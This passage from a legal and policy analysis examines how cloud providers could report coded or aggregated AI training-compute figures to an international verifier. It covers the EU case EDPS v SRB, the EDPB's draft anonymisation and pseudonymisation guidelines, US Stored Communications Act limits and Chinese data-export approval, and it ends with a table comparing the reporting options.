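5. Alder now has the same code on all six lists. The verifier decrypts the sizes, adds them up for each code and finds one code with a total of 5.1 × 10²⁵ operations.
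6. The verifier asks the providers who this is. Each removes its own secret in turn, and the last one recovers the number that stands for Alder and looks it up in a public register.

The companies that stayed below the limit remain anonymous, unless the job sizes reveal who they are. Google has published a similar method for adding up figures attached to matching entries, which it designed to measure whether people who saw an advertisement later bought something. Organising the exchange is therefore a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. Hundreds of providers would find it hard to pass lists round in this way, but a few national authorities could do it for them. The Irish, American and Chinese offices would each keep a secret in their own country, and the verifier could identify a tenant only with the help of all three.

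That arrangement would also let any one of them block an identification, so the treaty would have to oblige them to cooperate. The procedure doesn't reveal whether a provider left a tenant off its list, so inspectors would have to check the list against billing records. A dishonest participant working with the verifier could add companies it doesn't serve to its list to see whether they matched. The codes may not stay secret forever, because a large quantum computer could break the version described here. The EDPB advises anyone who uses codes to plan for replacing algorithms that become weak.

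### Coded data after EDPS v SRB

The leading European case on coded data arose from the collapse of Banco Popular Español in June 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It invited their comments, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes to people. Several shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

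The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. The EU's General Court annulled that decision in April 2023, and the Court of Justice overturned the annulment on 4 September 2025. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* (2025) explains that whether coded data is personal data depends partly on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025) notes that this duty applies when an organisation collects the data. The SRB knew who everyone was at that point, so it didn't matter whether Deloitte could identify them later.

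The ruling changes little for the specimen declaration, because a company's name is normally not personal data. It would matter only if the declaration contained a code for a person, such as the named contact or a founder who counts as the group's parent.

Even then, the verifier would struggle to qualify as a recipient that can't identify anyone. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB considers identification reasonably likely if the law gives the recipient a way to obtain the missing information. A treaty that let the verifier demand the name behind a suspicious code would provide such a way. Limiting this power to rare cases probably wouldn't help. In *Breyer*, the website operator could find out who used an IP address only through the authorities, for instance after a cyberattack, and the Court thought that could be enough.

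Under the draft guidelines, coded data are personal for the verifier too if it is likely to pass them to someone who may be able to identify the people in them. This could easily happen if member governments had access, and the EDPB specifically mentions foreign intelligence agencies as bodies that the law might not restrain. The EDPB also gives less weight to a contractual promise not to identify anyone than to a legal ban, so a ban in the treaty would be stronger, unless there was evidence that governments would ignore it.

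Under the draft, data that are personal for the sender are also personal for a recipient that handles them on the sender's behalf, even if the recipient can't identify the people concerned. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes this as striking because, on its reading, the SRB case was about that kind of recipient. The rule wouldn't cover a verifier, which would act for itself, but a contractor that made codes for the Irish authority would be in the same position as the authority.

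The sender gains least from the ruling. According to the EDPB, a company that can still identify the contact must treat the coded data as personal and comply with all its GDPR duties. It would need a legal basis for the disclosure and would have to tell the contact who receives the data. The draft leaves some doubt about whether the company would also need a transfer ground if the verifier couldn't identify anyone, and a cautious company would assume it did.

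The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, so the final version may differ. The EU may also amend the GDPR's definition of personal data, though the member states oppose the change.

### The pseudonymisation guidelines

Pseudonymisation is the GDPR's term for processing personal data so that nobody can link them to a person without separate, protected information, such as a key. The EDPB adopted guidelines on pseudonymisation as a consultation draft on 16 January 2025, and that still seems to be the latest version. It was still working on them when it consulted stakeholders at an event in December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation* (2026). The draft came before the SRB ruling and is stricter in one respect. It treats coded data as personal even if different parties hold the data and the key,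 provided that somebody could reasonably combine them.

The guidelines treat codes as a safeguard and coded data as still protected by the GDPR. Codes can help a company that relies on legitimate interests, because they reduce the risk to the people concerned. When foreign authorities might demand transferred data, codes can also supplement the other transfer safeguards, but not replace them.

The guidelines also advise senders to leave out the codes unless the recipient needs them to link records or send something back. By that test, the declaration shouldn't include a code for the contact, because the verifier can send questions to the provider and refer to the job. It can include the company's code, which the verifier needs to add up the developer's jobs.

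Organisations need a legal basis to combine their coded data, and should check whether combining it makes anyone easier to identify. Few of the tenants in a matching procedure would be individuals. For those who were, a statute requiring the procedure could provide the legal basis.

Replacing names with codes doesn't avoid Article 32 of the Data Act, because chip-hours are non-personal data whether or not a name is attached. But it makes a conflict with trade secret law less likely. A tenant could hardly complain of losing a secret if the verifier didn't know whose chip-hours it had received, unless the site and dates revealed the tenant's identity. Reporting a total for many tenants would be safer.

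### Codes and totals under American law

In version B, the Stored Communications Act probably lets the provider send even customers' names to a foreign verifier, so codes would matter mainly if the Commerce Department collected the declarations. The Act protects any record "pertaining to a subscriber" and has no exception for records without names. A coded entry about Alder's job still concerns one subscriber, so the provider would be unwise to send it to the department without Alder's consent or a new statute.

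A total has a better chance of falling outside the Stored Communications Act's limits on disclosure, since a figure for hundreds of customers arguably doesn't pertain to any one of them. Congress treated totals differently from individual records in the Communications Act, which lets telephone companies disclose "aggregate customer information". The Stored Communications Act has no similar clause, and a court could read that omission as supporting or weakening the argument. The argument would fail for a data centre with one tenant, because the total would describe that tenant alone.

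Codes would probably make compulsory reporting look more reasonable under the Fourth Amendment, because the government would learn less about each customer. The provider could still object to disclosing its own business records. Codes would also make no difference under the Justice Department's bulk-data rule, which covers sensitive data about Americans even if the sender has encrypted them or removed the names. However, the specimen is far below that rule's thresholds.

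### Codes and totals under Chinese law and in contracts

In version C, the provider would still need approval under Article 36 of the Data Security Law before giving a foreign enforcement authority a coded declaration or even a total. The Personal Information Protection Law excludes anonymised data, but only if nobody can identify the person or reverse the process. A keyed code for the named contact would not count as anonymised because the key holder could reverse it.

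Totals might worry Chinese officials more than individual records. A tenant has little to fear from a national figure, but the state might not want foreigners to know how much of the country's AI capacity is in use each quarter. But Beijing publishes its total capacity, so it might accept an annual figure. Codes would still help in negotiations, since officials could more easily approve a file that didn't name China's leading developers.

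A provider's contracts may also protect more than the tenant's name. A coded entry could breach CoreWeave's confidential contract with OpenAI if the site and size identified OpenAI. CoreWeave's right to keep anonymous statistics on Meta's usage doesn't clearly allow it to send them to a verifier. For a voluntary declaration, the provider should get the tenant's consent even if it uses codes. A total across dozens of tenants is much less likely to breach a contract, but a small provider with two large tenants can't report such a total.

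The table compares the options on the assumption that the named contact's details stay with the provider.

| What the verifier receives | Remaining legal exposure | Value for verification |
|---|---|---|
| Full company names | High: contracts and trade secret law protect the tenant, a US agency needs consent or a new statute, and China must approve | High: the verifier can add up each developer's jobs and check ownership |
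| Codes that differ between providers | Medium: the site, dates and size may identify a large tenant, and the American and Chinese obstacles remain | Low: the verifier can check single jobs but will miss a split run |
| Shared codes, or private set intersection | Medium: the same obstacles remain, and one correct guess may expose all of a tenant's jobs | Fairly high: the verifier can detect a split run and ask for the name only if the sum exceeds the limit |
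| Totals over many tenants | Low, except that China must still approve | Low for limits on developers; good for national limits and capacity checks |
| Totals over one to three tenants | Close to that of full names if one tenant dominates | Limited: the verifier may learn that someone exceeded the limit, but not who |
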